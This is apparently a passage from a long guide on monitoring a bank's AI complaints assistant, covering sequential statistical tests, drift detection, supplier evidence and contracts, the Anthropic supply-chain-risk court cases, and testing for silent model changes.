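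The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 52 weekly tests, each one may raise a false alarm only about 0.1% of the time, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5%. But the stricter level makes real changes harder to detect, and the bank has to decide in advance how many tests it will run. If each test reuses the earlier weeks' data, the correction is also stricter than necessary, because it ignores the overlap between tests.

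A low false-alarm rate alone doesn't show that a monitor works, because a monitor that never raises an alarm has no false alarms. Singh also tried maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two datasets as a whole. With its default settings, it raised almost no false alarms but missed almost all the changes Singh introduced. Buyers should therefore ask for both a monitor's false-alarm rate and its detection delay.

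### Control charts

Factories have used control charts for repeated checks since the 1920s, when Walter Shewhart of Bell Labs devised them. A control chart plots one figure per period, with a centre line at the normal level and limits three standard deviations above and below it. A point outside the limits is a reason to investigate.

Suppose the assistant drafts 10,000 letters a month and the software firm scans 2,000 of them each week. At the normal leak rate of 0.3%, the firm expects six leaks a week, with a standard deviation of about 2.4, so the upper limit is just over 13 and the chart signals at 14. Chance alone produces a week with 14 or more leaks about once in five years. If the true rate rises to 1%, the chart will probably signal in the first week. If it rises only to 0.4%, the average wait for a signal is about 29 weeks.

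For small, lasting changes, a cumulative chart is faster because it adds up evidence from week to week. The firm could subtract seven from each week's count, keep a running total, and reset the total to zero whenever it becomes negative. The total keeps returning to zero at six leaks a week but grows by about one a week at eight, and the firm investigates once it reaches a preset level. The Page–Hinkley test is a common version. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) reports using it on customer support data from two companies to watch a rate that had been about 1%. It flagged the company whose rate had shifted after 664 of 1,106 examples and raised no alarm for the stable one, but this trial used only old data.

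A control chart compares the assistant with its own past, so it can signal a rise from 0.1% to 0.3% even though both are within the limit. It needs a reliable record of normal behaviour to set its levels. It will eventually raise a false alarm, and its designer can control only the average time until that happens, called the *average run length*.

### A score that anyone can check at any time

An *e-process* gives an auditor a stronger guarantee, one that holds however often people look and whenever they decide to stop. It is a running score of evidence against a claim such as "the leak rate is acceptable". The score starts at 1 and never goes below zero. If the claim is true, the score's average value is at most 1 whenever the auditor stops, even if they decide when to stop by watching the score. The score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one pound and bets against the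 claim, at odds that are fair or unfavourable to the gambler if the claim is true.

A gambler at fair odds rarely turns one pound into 20. *Ville's inequality*, which the French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939, makes this exact. If the claim is true, then for any α between 0 and 1:

P(the score ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

With α = 5%, the alarm level is 20. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, whether the auditor checks once a year or after every letter.

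The simplest e-process is a likelihood ratio, which compares how well two rates explain the data. Here the rates are 0.5%, the highest acceptable rate, and 1%, a rate the bank would want to know about. A leak is twice as likely at 1% as at 0.5%, so each leak doubles the score. A clean output is slightly less likely at 1%, so each one multiplies the score by 0.99 / 0.995, or about 0.995. At a true rate of 0.5%, the average multiplier is 0.005 × 2 + 0.995 × (0.99 / 0.995) = 1, so the bet is fair.

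If the true rate is 1%, the logarithm of the score grows on average by 0.01 × ln 2 + 0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.995), or about 0.00194 per output. The alarm level is ln 20, or about 3.0, so the score reaches it after roughly 3.0 / 0.00194 = 1,540 outputs. That is less than five days of letters. The wait depends heavily on the true rate:

| True leak rate | Outputs until the alarm, on average |
|---|---|
| 0.5% or less | At most a 5% chance of ever alarming |
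| 0.7% | Often never |
| 1% | About 1,540 |
| 2% | About 340 |
| 5% | About 100 |

At a true rate of 0.7%, the assistant is over its 0.5% limit, yet the score tends to shrink because 0.5% fits the data better than 1% does. The score tends to grow only if the true rate is above about 0.72%. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) warns of this problem, in which a badly chosen alternative leaves the score unable to detect a false claim. The usual remedy is to average several scores with different alternatives, since the average is also an e-process. An average of scores for 0.7%, 1% and 2% would detect a true rate of 0.7%, but only after about 11,000 outputs. If the true rate were 1%, detection would take at most about 2,100 outputs, up from 1,540 with the single score.

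If the scanner finds 60% of leaks, true rates of 0.5% and 1% appear as 0.3% and 0.6%, so the test should compare those lower rates. The average wait at a true rate of 1% then rises to about 2,600 outputs.

A long good record can also delay the alarm. After 10,000 outputs at a true rate of 0.3%, the score will be so low that if the rate jumped to 1%, it would take about 15,000 more outputs to get back to 1. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) describes a standard fix, which is to start a new test at regular intervals and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. This weakens the guarantee. With monthly starts and α = 5%, false alarms will eventually happen, but the first will take at least 20 months on average.

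If none of these tests raises an alarm, that does not prove the assistant is within its limit. To show that it is, the firm has to bet against the opposite claim, that the rate is at least 0.5%. If the true rate is 0.3%, a score with 0.3% as its alternative reaches 20 after about 6,400 outputs on average. A single check of 3,700 outputs would succeed a little more than half the time, but only if nobody looked at the results early or extended the sample after a disappointing result.

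### How these methods have performed

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) compares how well several of these methods detect changes in an AI judge. Many companies use such a model to score their product's answers, and it can change without notice because it usually belongs to another company. For every five new items, Li's monitor also gives the judge one answer from a fixed set of 200 that people have already scored. These answers never change, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores shifts, the judge must have changed.

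Each test used a stream of 1,200 items, with a change after the first 300, and Li ran it 60 times. One of the changes was a real switch to a newer and slightly more lenient judge:

| Method | False alarms when nothing changed | Detected the new judge |
|---|---|---|
| E-process | 3% | 97% |
| Page–Hinkley test | 8% | 8% |
| Ordinary test repeated after every observation | 75% | 73% |

The repeated ordinary test did not score higher mainly because 16 of its 60 alarms came before the change. The e-process took a median of 498 items to detect the new judge, 370 to detect a real change to stricter instructions, and 120 to detect a larger artificial change. On a second dataset, of summaries, it detected the new judge in 83% of runs.

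How well the e-process worked depended heavily on how much human-scored material it had. With 50 answers and one recheck for every 20 items, it detected the new judge in only 7% of runs. Li also replayed existing datasets and inserted the changes at a known point, so the test conditions were tidier than those of a live service.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) addresses the shortage of human labels. At each step, the monitor received one question with a verified answer and 15 that only another AI model had answered, and it used the verified answers to correct that model's bias. The researchers introduced harder questions at step 200, and the average error since the start passed its limit at step 280. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for a monitor that used only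 the verified answers. False alarms stayed below the 15% target throughout.

The extra labels saved about 30 steps, but the monitor was still more than 200 steps late. Part of the delay came from using an average since the start, which includes all the good early results and so takes a while to show a decline.

Both methods build on work by Podkopaev and Ramdas, among others, and their guarantees hold only if the data meet the assumptions. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) tested a monitor on forecasts of quantities such as electricity use, traffic and weather. Its guarantee depended on the order of the observations carrying no information. On artificial data that met this assumption, at most one run in 60 raised an alarm. On real data, all 135 runs raised one, compared with the roughly seven that the guarantee would have allowed. In the worst case, the automatic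 response to the alarms made the forecasts many times less accurate than they would have been without the monitor.

The bank's data could break the assumptions too, for example if a card failure causes hundreds of similar complaints that trigger the same leak. Before relying on a monitor, the software firm should run it on several months of records from a period that people have checked and found normal. If it raises alarms constantly on those records, the theoretical guarantee is irrelevant. The alarm should alert a person rather than change the assistant automatically, at least until the firm knows how often it is wrong.

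### Late and missing outcomes

A scanner can check a letter for leaked phone numbers immediately, but the bank may not learn for months whether the letter treated a customer fairly. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method accepts outcomes that arrive late and in batches, but no method can use an outcome before it arrives. If a test needs 1,540 outcomes and each takes eight weeks, the alarm will come eight weeks after the last of those letters is sent.

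Late outcomes also make recent work look better than it is. If half of all appeals arrive within six weeks, letters sent six weeks ago have drawn only half of their eventual appeals. The bank should therefore group appeals by the date of the letter and compare groups at the same age, for example by the share of each month's letters appealed within six weeks.

Some outcomes are never reported. For example, customers who give up do not appeal, and they may be the ones the assistant treated worst. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classes 53% of verified public AI incidents as silent. Ordinary software monitoring checks whether a system responds, how quickly and with how many errors. A system can pass all these checks while giving a group of users wrong answers.

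The bank can replace some of the missing outcomes with other signals. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests several, including corrections by people and error rates for particular groups. Each can mislead when used alone. For example, corrections also fall when employees stop reading the drafts. Having an experienced employee grade a small random sample of letters every week is slower and more expensive, but the sample includes letters to customers who never complained again.

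### Changes that do no harm

With enough data, a test can detect a real but harmless change. When the bank introduces a new card, complaints about it will change the mix of words and subjects, and a monitor that compares inputs will report drift even if every draft is still correct. Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that a monitor should raise an alarm only when a change is harmful. The user chooses a measure of error and a tolerance, such as five percentage points. The method calculates an upper bound on the error before the system's launch and a lower bound on the error now, and it raises an alarm only when the current lower bound exceeds the earlier upper bound by more than the tolerance.

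In one experiment, a program that reads handwritten digits received distorted images. Some distortions did little harm. Only shifting the digit's position consistently did serious harm, even though people would see it as the least harmful change. People's impressions of which changes matter are therefore a poor substitute for measuring errors.

Even a measure of accuracy can move for harmless reasons. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) studied models that predict which American homeowners will repay their mortgages early. For one model on a yearly retraining schedule, Xu held the link between scores and outcomes constant and simulated outcomes for each month's actual loans. The simulations reproduced 78% of the monthly variation in a standard accuracy measure, with an uncertainty range of 57% to 100%. Most of the monthly movement in such a measure may therefore come from chance and from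 changes in the mix and number of loans.

An average can also hide real harm. Suppose 5% of complaints come from customers who write in another language, and the assistant leaks personal data in 2% of those cases and 0.3% of the rest. The overall rate is 0.385%, which is within the limit. Li found the same effect when quality fell in only one subject area. Monitoring the overall average never detected the mild version, but monitoring each area separately did. Separate tests need more data and a correction for the number of tests, so the bank should choose in advance the few groups for which a failure would matter most.

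### Harms too rare to sample

Some failures, such as a draft that persuades a fraud victim to send the thief more money, are so serious that even one in a million letters would be too many. By the rule of three, the bank would need about three million letters without such a failure to show that the rate is below one in a million. At 10,000 letters a month, that would take 25 years, and the assistant would have changed many times by then.

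The bank can instead test the steps that would all have to fail for a dangerous letter to go out. Suppose the assistant writes such a draft once in 10,000 letters, the filter misses one in 50 of these drafts, and employees miss one in ten of those that get past the filter. If the failures are independent, a dangerous letter goes out once in five million letters. The bank can use planted cases to measure how often the filter and employees miss these drafts, with fairly little work. But the failures are probably not independent, because a strangely worded complaint may confuse both the assistant and the filter, and employees may read less carefully when they trust the filter. If employees miss half of the drafts that get past the filter, the rate rises to one in a million.

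The result is an argument based partly on measurements, so a report should not present it as a measured rate. Limiting the damage is often more useful than making the estimate more precise, for example with a rule that no letter about a suspected fraud may contain payment instructions. A single confirmed case should also start an investigation immediately. In the e-process above, one leak only doubles the score, which is reasonable when a phone number appears in a log but far too weak a response when a customer has lost their savings.

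## Obtaining evidence from suppliers

The bank can plant fake fraud complaints and count leaked phone numbers without anybody's permission. But it needs evidence from other companies to find out whether the model provider keeps copies of customers' letters, or whether the model behind a version name is still the one the software firm tested. The bank has to identify those companies, work out which of its claims depend on each of them, agree what evidence they will supply, check the evidence as it arrives, and decide in advance what to do if it stops arriving.

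### Mapping the chain

Companies often don't know whose AI they are using. In its 2025 review of large Australian financial firms, APRA found that suppliers increasingly build AI into ordinary software, platforms and programming tools. The firms had trouble seeing the underlying models, the sources of the training data and their suppliers' own suppliers, known as *fourth parties*. This made it harder for them to assess performance, bias and security themselves. APRA expects firms to map the whole supply chain, including fourth parties. It also found that boards relied too heavily on vendors' presentations and summaries.

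Sheh and Geappen (2025), in *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, give the example of a tablet that runs medical record software. A routine update adds an AI keyboard that predicts the next word, and a model that nobody at the clinic chose begins to influence patients' records. They propose a simple map that people without AI expertise can draw. It divides the chain into data, models, programs and infrastructure, and the organisation lists who creates, hosts and uses each part. For the complaints assistant, it might look like this:

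| Component | What the assistant uses | Who creates or selects it | Who stores or runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The text that trained the model | Countless authors; the model provider selects it | Websites and the model provider |
| Data | Complaints and fee schedules | Customers and the bank | The software firm's cloud company |
| Model | The language model | Model provider | The model provider, or a cloud company that offers the model under licence |
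| Program | Instructions, fraud filter and leak scanner | The software firm, and outside programmers who write the open-source parts | The software firm's cloud company |
| Infrastructure | Servers and AI chips | Hardware makers | Cloud companies |

The map now shows at least five companies, up from the original three. It also shows that the company that made the model may not be the one that runs it. A host may compress a model to save money, so the results of testing one host's copy may not hold for another's.

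EU data protection law helps the bank begin to map its suppliers. Because complaints contain personal data, the software firm needs the bank's authorisation to pass them to another company, and it must tell the bank about changes to the companies it uses. The resulting list omits anyone who never handles the complaints, such as the programmers who wrote the leak scanner.

The map should include version numbers. Sheh and Geappen compare these to the batch numbers that food manufacturers record for their ingredients, which let them recall only the contaminated products. If the model provider announces a flaw in one version, the bank should be able to find out the same day whether its assistant uses that version.

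### Which claims depend on whom

The next step is to list the bank's own claims and trace each one back to the companies it depends on:

| The bank's claim | Companies it depends on | Can the bank check it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud complaints reach a human | Software firm; also the model provider, if the filter uses the model | Yes, with planted complaints |
| Letters mention the right to appeal | Software firm and model provider | Yes, by reading letters |
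| Nobody trains a model on customers' letters | Software firm, model provider and cloud companies | No |
| The bank hears of changes before they take effect | Software firm and model provider | Only afterwards, and only in part |

The bank can test most claims about what the assistant produces, so it needs evidence from its suppliers mainly for claims about what happens on their premises. Separating these two kinds of claim shortens the list of requests, and suppliers are more likely to answer five specific questions than two hundred general ones.

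### What European law makes suppliers hand over

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give documentation to companies that want to build on it. The documentation must explain the model's capabilities and limits well enough for those companies to meet their own duties. The minimum contents include the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, general design, input limits, and the type and origin of its training data, but not test results. The provider must keep the documentation up to date, which is a weaker duty than warning customers before a change. The provider may protect its trade secrets, and providers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

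For high-risk systems, the Act also requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the suppliers will give. The provider must give deployers instructions that cover accuracy, known risks, human oversight and planned changes. Deployers must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell the provider about serious incidents. Lawmakers have postponed these duties, along with others.

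In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that AI agents widen the information gaps between model providers, system providers and deployers, and that disclosure duties do not solve the problem of responsibility divided among many parties. If the assistant could look up accounts and issue refunds, for example, the model provider's logs would show the requests and the bank's logs would show the payments. Neither company could reconstruct the whole sequence from its own records.

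The assistant is probably not a high-risk system. The software firm is therefore entitled to basic documentation from the model provider, but the Act gives the bank no comparable right to documentation from either company. The bank has to get any other evidence it needs through its contract.

### What to put in the contract

APRA found that firms' contracts often lagged behind their use of AI. It saw little evidence of specific terms on audit rights, model updates, incident notification or changes to data handling. A contract can mention all four and still be useless if the wording is vague. The periods in this table are only illustrations:

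| Subject | Too vague to enforce | Specific enough to check |
|---|---|---|
| Audit rights | The supplier will cooperate with reasonable requests | The bank or a shared auditor may examine named records once a year and after any serious incident |
| Model updates | The supplier may improve the service at any time | The supplier gives 30 days' notice and keeps the old version available until the tests are finished; it may make urgent security fixes at once if it tells the bank the same day |
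| Incidents | The supplier will report incidents promptly | The supplier reports any confirmed leak within 24 hours, even if another company caused it |
| Data handling | The supplier follows industry standards | Nobody trains on customers' letters; every company deletes them within 30 days; the bank hears before a new company or country receives them |

The bank has no contract with the model provider, so these terms depend on what the provider has promised the software firm. A small firm that buys access on standard terms may have no right to notice, in which case it can't honestly promise notice to the bank. Before it negotiates, the bank should ask to see the firm's contract with the provider. If those terms are weak, the firm can still promise to pass on news within a day of hearing it, and to run a fixed set of test complaints every morning, which might reveal an unannounced change.

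### What each kind of evidence proves

Suppliers can offer evidence in several forms, and each one leaves the bank with something it still has to trust:

| Evidence | What it establishes | What the bank must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The supplier gave this answer on this date | That the answer is true and its author was in a position to know |
| Audit report | An auditor examined named controls at a date or over a period | The auditor's work; everything outside its scope; everything since |
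| AI bill of materials | The supplier lists these components | That the list is complete and the components work well |
| Signed build record | This exact file came from this source code by this process | That the code is good, the signing key is safe and this file is the one in use |
| Live evidence feed | The supplier's instruments recently produced these figures | That the instruments work and the supplier sends every result |
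| Hardware attestation | A particular program is running in a protected part of a genuine chip | The chip's maker, the program itself and the people with access to the machine |

A questionnaire is the weakest of these forms of evidence, but a false written answer at least gives the bank grounds for a claim. Questions work better when they ask for a record rather than a yes. Almost every supplier will say yes to "Do you test your fraud filter?", but one that hasn't tested it will find it hard to answer "When did you last test it, and how many complaints did it miss?"

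An *AI bill of materials* is an inventory of the models, datasets and software inside a product. Two established formats for listing software components, SPDX and CycloneDX, have added fields for a model's training data, origin, licence and integrity. Sheh and Geappen compare these inventories to the ingredients list on a packet of food. *Model cards*, in which developers describe a model's performance and intended uses, are closer to the nutrition label. CISA, a US government cybersecurity agency, runs a community project on which fields the inventories need for AI. A British project called TAIBOM is meant to cover more, from training data to the results a system produces, including ways to check subjective claims about quality. When Sheh and Geappen wrote in 2025, it still dealt only with single neural networks. For the bank, an inventory is good evidence that the assistant uses a certain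 model, but it doesn't show whether the model keeps account numbers out of letters.

A *signed build record* is a statement, signed by the build system, that links a program's cryptographic fingerprint to the source files and steps that produced the program. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the program, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. Anyone who receives the program can recompute the fingerprint and compare it with the one in the record. This works well for software that the bank installs on its own computers, but not for a model on somebody else's server, because the bank never receives a file to fingerprint.

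A live feed provides the most current evidence. It should include how many outputs the scanner checked and whether it caught the test leaks that the firm planted, so that the bank can tell a week without leaks from a week when the scanner was broken.

Hardware attestation can replace some of the trust in the company that runs the server. It relies on a *secure enclave*, a protected part of a processor whose contents other software on the machine, including the owner's, should not be able to read or alter. An auditor could use one to test a secret model with secret questions:

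1. The model provider loads its model and an agreed testing program into the enclave.
2. The chip computes a fingerprint of what is inside and signs it with a key that depends on a secret built into the hardware.
3. The auditor checks the signature and the fingerprint, then sends test questions in an encrypted form that only that enclave can read.
4. The enclave returns a signed score. The provider has not seen the questions, and the auditor has not seen the model.

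Researchers at the University of Cambridge built a prototype of this kind, Attestable Audits, in 2025 and used it to run standard benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1. It shows that the method can work with an openly available model, which is a much easier case than a model that is a company's most valuable secret. The slowdown may be modest on suitable hardware. In 2024, Phala Network, which sells this kind of computing, measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical language-model queries on Nvidia's H100 chips.

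The protection also has limits. In 2025 researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to show that somebody with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from such chips with less than $1,000 of equipment. The company with physical access is often the one the bank is trying not to have to trust. A signed score from an enclave is evidence about the model that was inside it, so it covers the bank's letters only if the model that writes them also runs in an enclave with the same fingerprint.

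### Why suppliers refuse, and what to offer them

Suppliers object that audits expose trade secrets, that details of their safeguards would help attackers, and that they can't answer thousands of customers one at a time. Brundage and colleagues accept that much of the information is legitimately confidential and needs an expert to interpret it, but point out that companies already share secrets under controlled terms with financial auditors, potential buyers and testing laboratories. An AI company could let a few members of an audit team read highly sensitive material on its premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. If some material is too sensitive even for that, an AI system could analyse it and give the auditors a summary.

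Disclosure can also come in tiers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that outsiders see a summarised or redacted report, while the company's board, its executives and sometimes regulators see the full version. This suits the bank, which doesn't need to know how a filter recognises an attack. Those details could help an attacker, but the date of the last test and the share of attacks the filter stopped would help much less. The bank should insist that the report it receives includes the scope, the number and seriousness of failures, and the conditions under which the conclusion holds, because a report without these gives it little evidence.

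The objection about numbers is a good one. If 2,000 customers each took up two days of a supplier's time every year, the supplier would need about 18 full-time employees to deal with them. A single shared audit at $600,000, the top of the range that Brundage and colleagues give for their least demanding level, would cost each customer $300. The European Banking Authority's 2019 guidelines on outsourcing allow banks to pool their audits of a common supplier. A pooled audit can establish how the model provider stores data and releases updates, but it won't test the model on one bank's fraud complaints, so each customer still has to do some testing of its own.

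More access doesn't remove an auditor's need to trust the company. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues do not think the top two levels are feasible yet.

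### How guarantees combine

Even if every supplier provides good evidence, the bank has to combine it, and each supplier's guarantee holds only under assumptions about other parties. Safety engineers have worked on this problem for machines. Schneider and Trapp developed *conditional safety certificates*, which link each guarantee to the demands that must be met for it to hold.

*WAP* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a baler, which a tractor pulls across a field to gather hay into bales. The baler can take over the tractor's speed and steering. Farmers may couple machines from many manufacturers, so nobody can analyse every combination in advance. Instead, experts check each machine's safety argument during development and issue a computer-readable certificate. When the farmer couples the machines, software compares each machine's demands with the others' guarantees,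 starting with the devices that depend on nothing else and working up to the baler.

The baler in the example has three levels of guarantee. With the highest, all its automatic features are available. With the middle one, they are available only in certain places, such as fields far from houses, where a sudden start is less likely to injure a bystander. The lowest is a default that the baler can always give, because it permits only very limited operation, without automatic steering or acceleration from a standstill.

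The bank's chain could use certificates of the same form:

| Party | Guarantee | Demands |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Version 7 answers every request made under its name | The host runs the file it received |
| Software firm | At least 98% of fraud complaints go straight to the fraud team | Version 7 is answering; the filter passed its latest monthly test |
| Bank | At least 98% of fraud complaints get an employee's attention the same day | The firm's guarantee holds; the fraud team has enough staff |

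Suppose the model provider replaces version 7 with version 8. The firm's first demand is no longer met, so its 98% guarantee lapses. It falls back to a default that it can always give, in which the assistant stops sorting and every complaint goes to a general queue that employees read. The bank's guarantee depended on the firm's, so it lapses too. Unless the bank has enough employees to read the whole queue each day, it can promise only a slower answer. The guarantees lapse because the firm's evidence was about version 7, not because anyone has found a fault in version 8, which may be better. Both guarantees return once the firm has tested version 8 and issued a new certificate.

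With six model updates a year and two weeks of testing after each, this strictness would keep the assistant in the fallback mode for 12 weeks, or about 23% of the year. The bank can avoid nearly all of that if the provider keeps version 7 running while the firm tests version 8. Overlap is therefore more useful to the bank than early notice of a switch that happens for everyone on the same day.

The method has never been easy to apply to AI, because the manufacturers in a field have to agree on standard definitions of the properties they guarantee, and model providers have no agreed definition of "behaves as before". The firm's demand in the table is therefore about the model's version, not its behaviour. If the provider alters the model without changing its name, and nobody can detect the change, the demand will wrongly appear to be met. Schneider and colleagues also warn that a combination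 of safe parts isn't automatically safe, so they let a certificate demand evidence from the running system as well. For example, the bank could demand that a planted complaint pass through the whole chain every morning. Schneider and colleagues used the baler as an illustration and called the certificates an "embryonic" version of a larger idea.

A certificate treats each guarantee as either holding or not, but real guarantees hold most of the time. Suppose the bank's promise needs three guarantees, each of which fails at most 1% of the time. If the failures always happen together, the promise holds 99% of the time. If they never overlap, it holds only 97% of the time. Without knowing how the failures coincide, the bank can count only on the lower figure:

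share of time with at least one failure ≤ 1% + 1% + 1% = 3%

Assuming that the failures are independent would hardly raise this figure, because 0.99³ is 97.03%. With 20 such guarantees, the bank could count on only 80%. A good map of the chain can raise the figure. For example, if the bank knows that model updates cause most of the failures at both the provider and the firm, it can count the time affected by those updates once instead of twice.

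The 1% figures are estimates. If each supplier has shown its figure with 95% confidence, the bank can be only 85% confident that all three are right. For the bank to be 95% confident in all three, each supplier would have to show its figure with about 98.3% confidence, which takes a larger sample.

### When the evidence stops

A supplier may fail to send a report because an employee is on holiday, because it is hiding a problem or because it has gone out of business. The bank can't tell which at first, so it should treat the result as unknown and not assume that the last pass still applies. Every item of evidence needs an expiry date and an agreed response if no replacement arrives by then. For example, if the weekly leak report is a week late, the bank's employees could start checking every draft for personal data. If it is a month late, the bank could stop using the drafts.

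That response is realistic only if the bank can manage without the assistant, and many firms have not checked whether they could. APRA found that some firms relied heavily on a single AI provider for several uses, and that few had robust contingency plans or had tested how they would leave or replace a critical provider. Such a firm is unlikely to act on missing evidence, because switching off the provider would stop much of its work. APRA expects firms to plan for plausible failures and to consider whether their exit arrangements would work.

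Twice a year, the bank could handle one day's complaints without the assistant and count how many letters its employees finish. It could also ask the software firm to run the test complaints on another company's model. A backup product built on the same model won't help if the fault is in that model, which is another reason to keep the map of the chain up to date. If many banks depend on the same provider, they may all look for a replacement in the same week, and no single bank can identify that risk from its own contracts.

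### When the supplier's influence is itself the risk

A 2026 legal dispute in the United States concerned how much control a supplier keeps over a model it has sold. The military used Anthropic's Claude under terms that barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Department of War, as the administration calls the Pentagon, demanded terms allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic refused to drop the restrictions, and in March the Secretary of War designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts and got opposite results.

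The government feared that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. In August, Judge Rita Lin rejected that argument in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it, or see what users type. To update a model, Anthropic must deliver a whole new one, which the department and its cloud companies test before use. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin found that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism.

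The U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit, which heard the challenge under the other law, asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, raised the concern that "the model is still unpredictable". On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The judges also found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential rather than over Anthropic's support for regulating AI.

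The judges disagreed about whether a supplier must intend harm to count as a risk. The law covers anyone who may "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a system. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to include ordinary skilful control. The majority's concern was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at hostile actors who use deception. Henderson considered that the majority's reading makes any contractor a risk if it is willing and able to enforce contract terms that the department finds too restrictive.

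Thayer (2026) presents the government's side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, and argues that the August ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet carry out such tasks reliably, and that its limits came from knowing how its models fail. It asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November.

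Much of the apparent conflict over the facts comes from treating different kinds of supplier influence as one. A supplier can train a model to refuse certain tasks before delivery, forbid certain uses by contract, or change the model after delivery. The evidence in California was that Anthropic could not change the military's models after delivery, while the appeals court relied on its ability to train in refusals and restrict uses by contract. The bank's model provider can do all three, because it runs the model on its own servers or those of a cloud company.

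The supplier's motive matters less to the bank than it did in court, because a well-meant update makes the bank's test results as out of date as a hostile one would. But if the bank rejected any supplier influence, it could hardly rent a model from anyone, and it would lose the supplier's quick fixes for security flaws. Before it signs, the bank can find many of the refusals by running its own complaints through the model, and it can read the forbidden uses in the contract. The supplier can still change the model later, however, so the bank needs notice, a period of overlap and fresh evidence for as long as it uses the assistant.

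## Testing a supplier's model from outside

A contract can require the software firm to announce changes, but the firm can pass on only what the model provider tells it. The firm and the bank can also check for changes themselves, the firm by sending test prompts to the model and the bank by sending test complaints to the assistant. They need to see only the answers. These tests can show whether the model has changed, whether it is the one the seller advertises, and whether it still does the bank's work well enough. A test that is good for one of these purposes is often poor for the others.

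### The dispute over GPT-4

In 2023 many users believed that GPT-4 was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared how GPT-4's March and June versions answered the same questions. When asked whether a number was prime, the March version was right 84% of the time and the June version 51%. The average answer to these questions shrank from 638 characters to four because the June version did not follow an instruction to think step by step. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without changes fell from 52% to 10%. The older GPT-3.5 improved on the prime-number questions, from 50% to 76%.

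*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply from July 2023, argued that the model's behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence it had lost ability. The June version added text around its code, which stopped the programs from running even when the code was correct. The first draft of the study had also tested the model only on prime numbers. When the critics tried 500 composite numbers, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite".

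The figures above come from a revised study that includes composite numbers. The March version still did much better, identifying about 70% of the composites. The choice of numbers probably explains why the critics got a different result. They used only composites with no factor below 30, whereas the revised study drew from all composites in its range, more than half of which are even. The March version could apparently recognise easy composites, such as even numbers.

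A change in format can still do damage, even when the writing is good. If the assistant started putting a note to the employee above each letter, some customers would receive the note. The bank should score format and content separately so that it knows which to fix.

Chen and colleagues compared two versions that OpenAI had openly labelled as different. An unannounced update is harder to study because nobody outside the company knows when to look for it.

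### Rerunning the same prompts

The simplest method is to save a set of prompts with rules for scoring the answers, and rerun them on a schedule. Reruns have the advantage of testing the customer's own task, but Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, go too far in calling continuous reruns "the only reliable defence against silent behavioural degradation".

The results are useful only if someone keeps them. *MOSS* (2026) describes a monitor for search and recommendation systems that uses another company's model as a judge. Each run saves the date, the judge's identity, the mean and median scores and the share of items that raised an alert. Software then compares the latest run with baselines from two time windows.

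Rerunning a test set is not a very sensitive way to detect small changes in a model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared models with *quantized* copies, which store the model's numbers less precisely to save money. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge exam, and its quantized copy scored 77.8%. Large test sets are also expensive to rerun. One project that tested five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

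One failed test is weak evidence that a supplier has changed its model, because a model can write different code each time it receives the same request. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day and a version that failed a security test the next. The paper suggests an unannounced change as the reason, but variation between responses could also explain it.

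### Comparing batches of answers

A *two-sample test* deals with this randomness by comparing two batches of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used 25 prompts and collected an average of ten answers to each from both a reference model and the service under test. They cut each answer off at 50 tokens, which are words or parts of words. The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test statistic, called the *maximum mean discrepancy*, is then:

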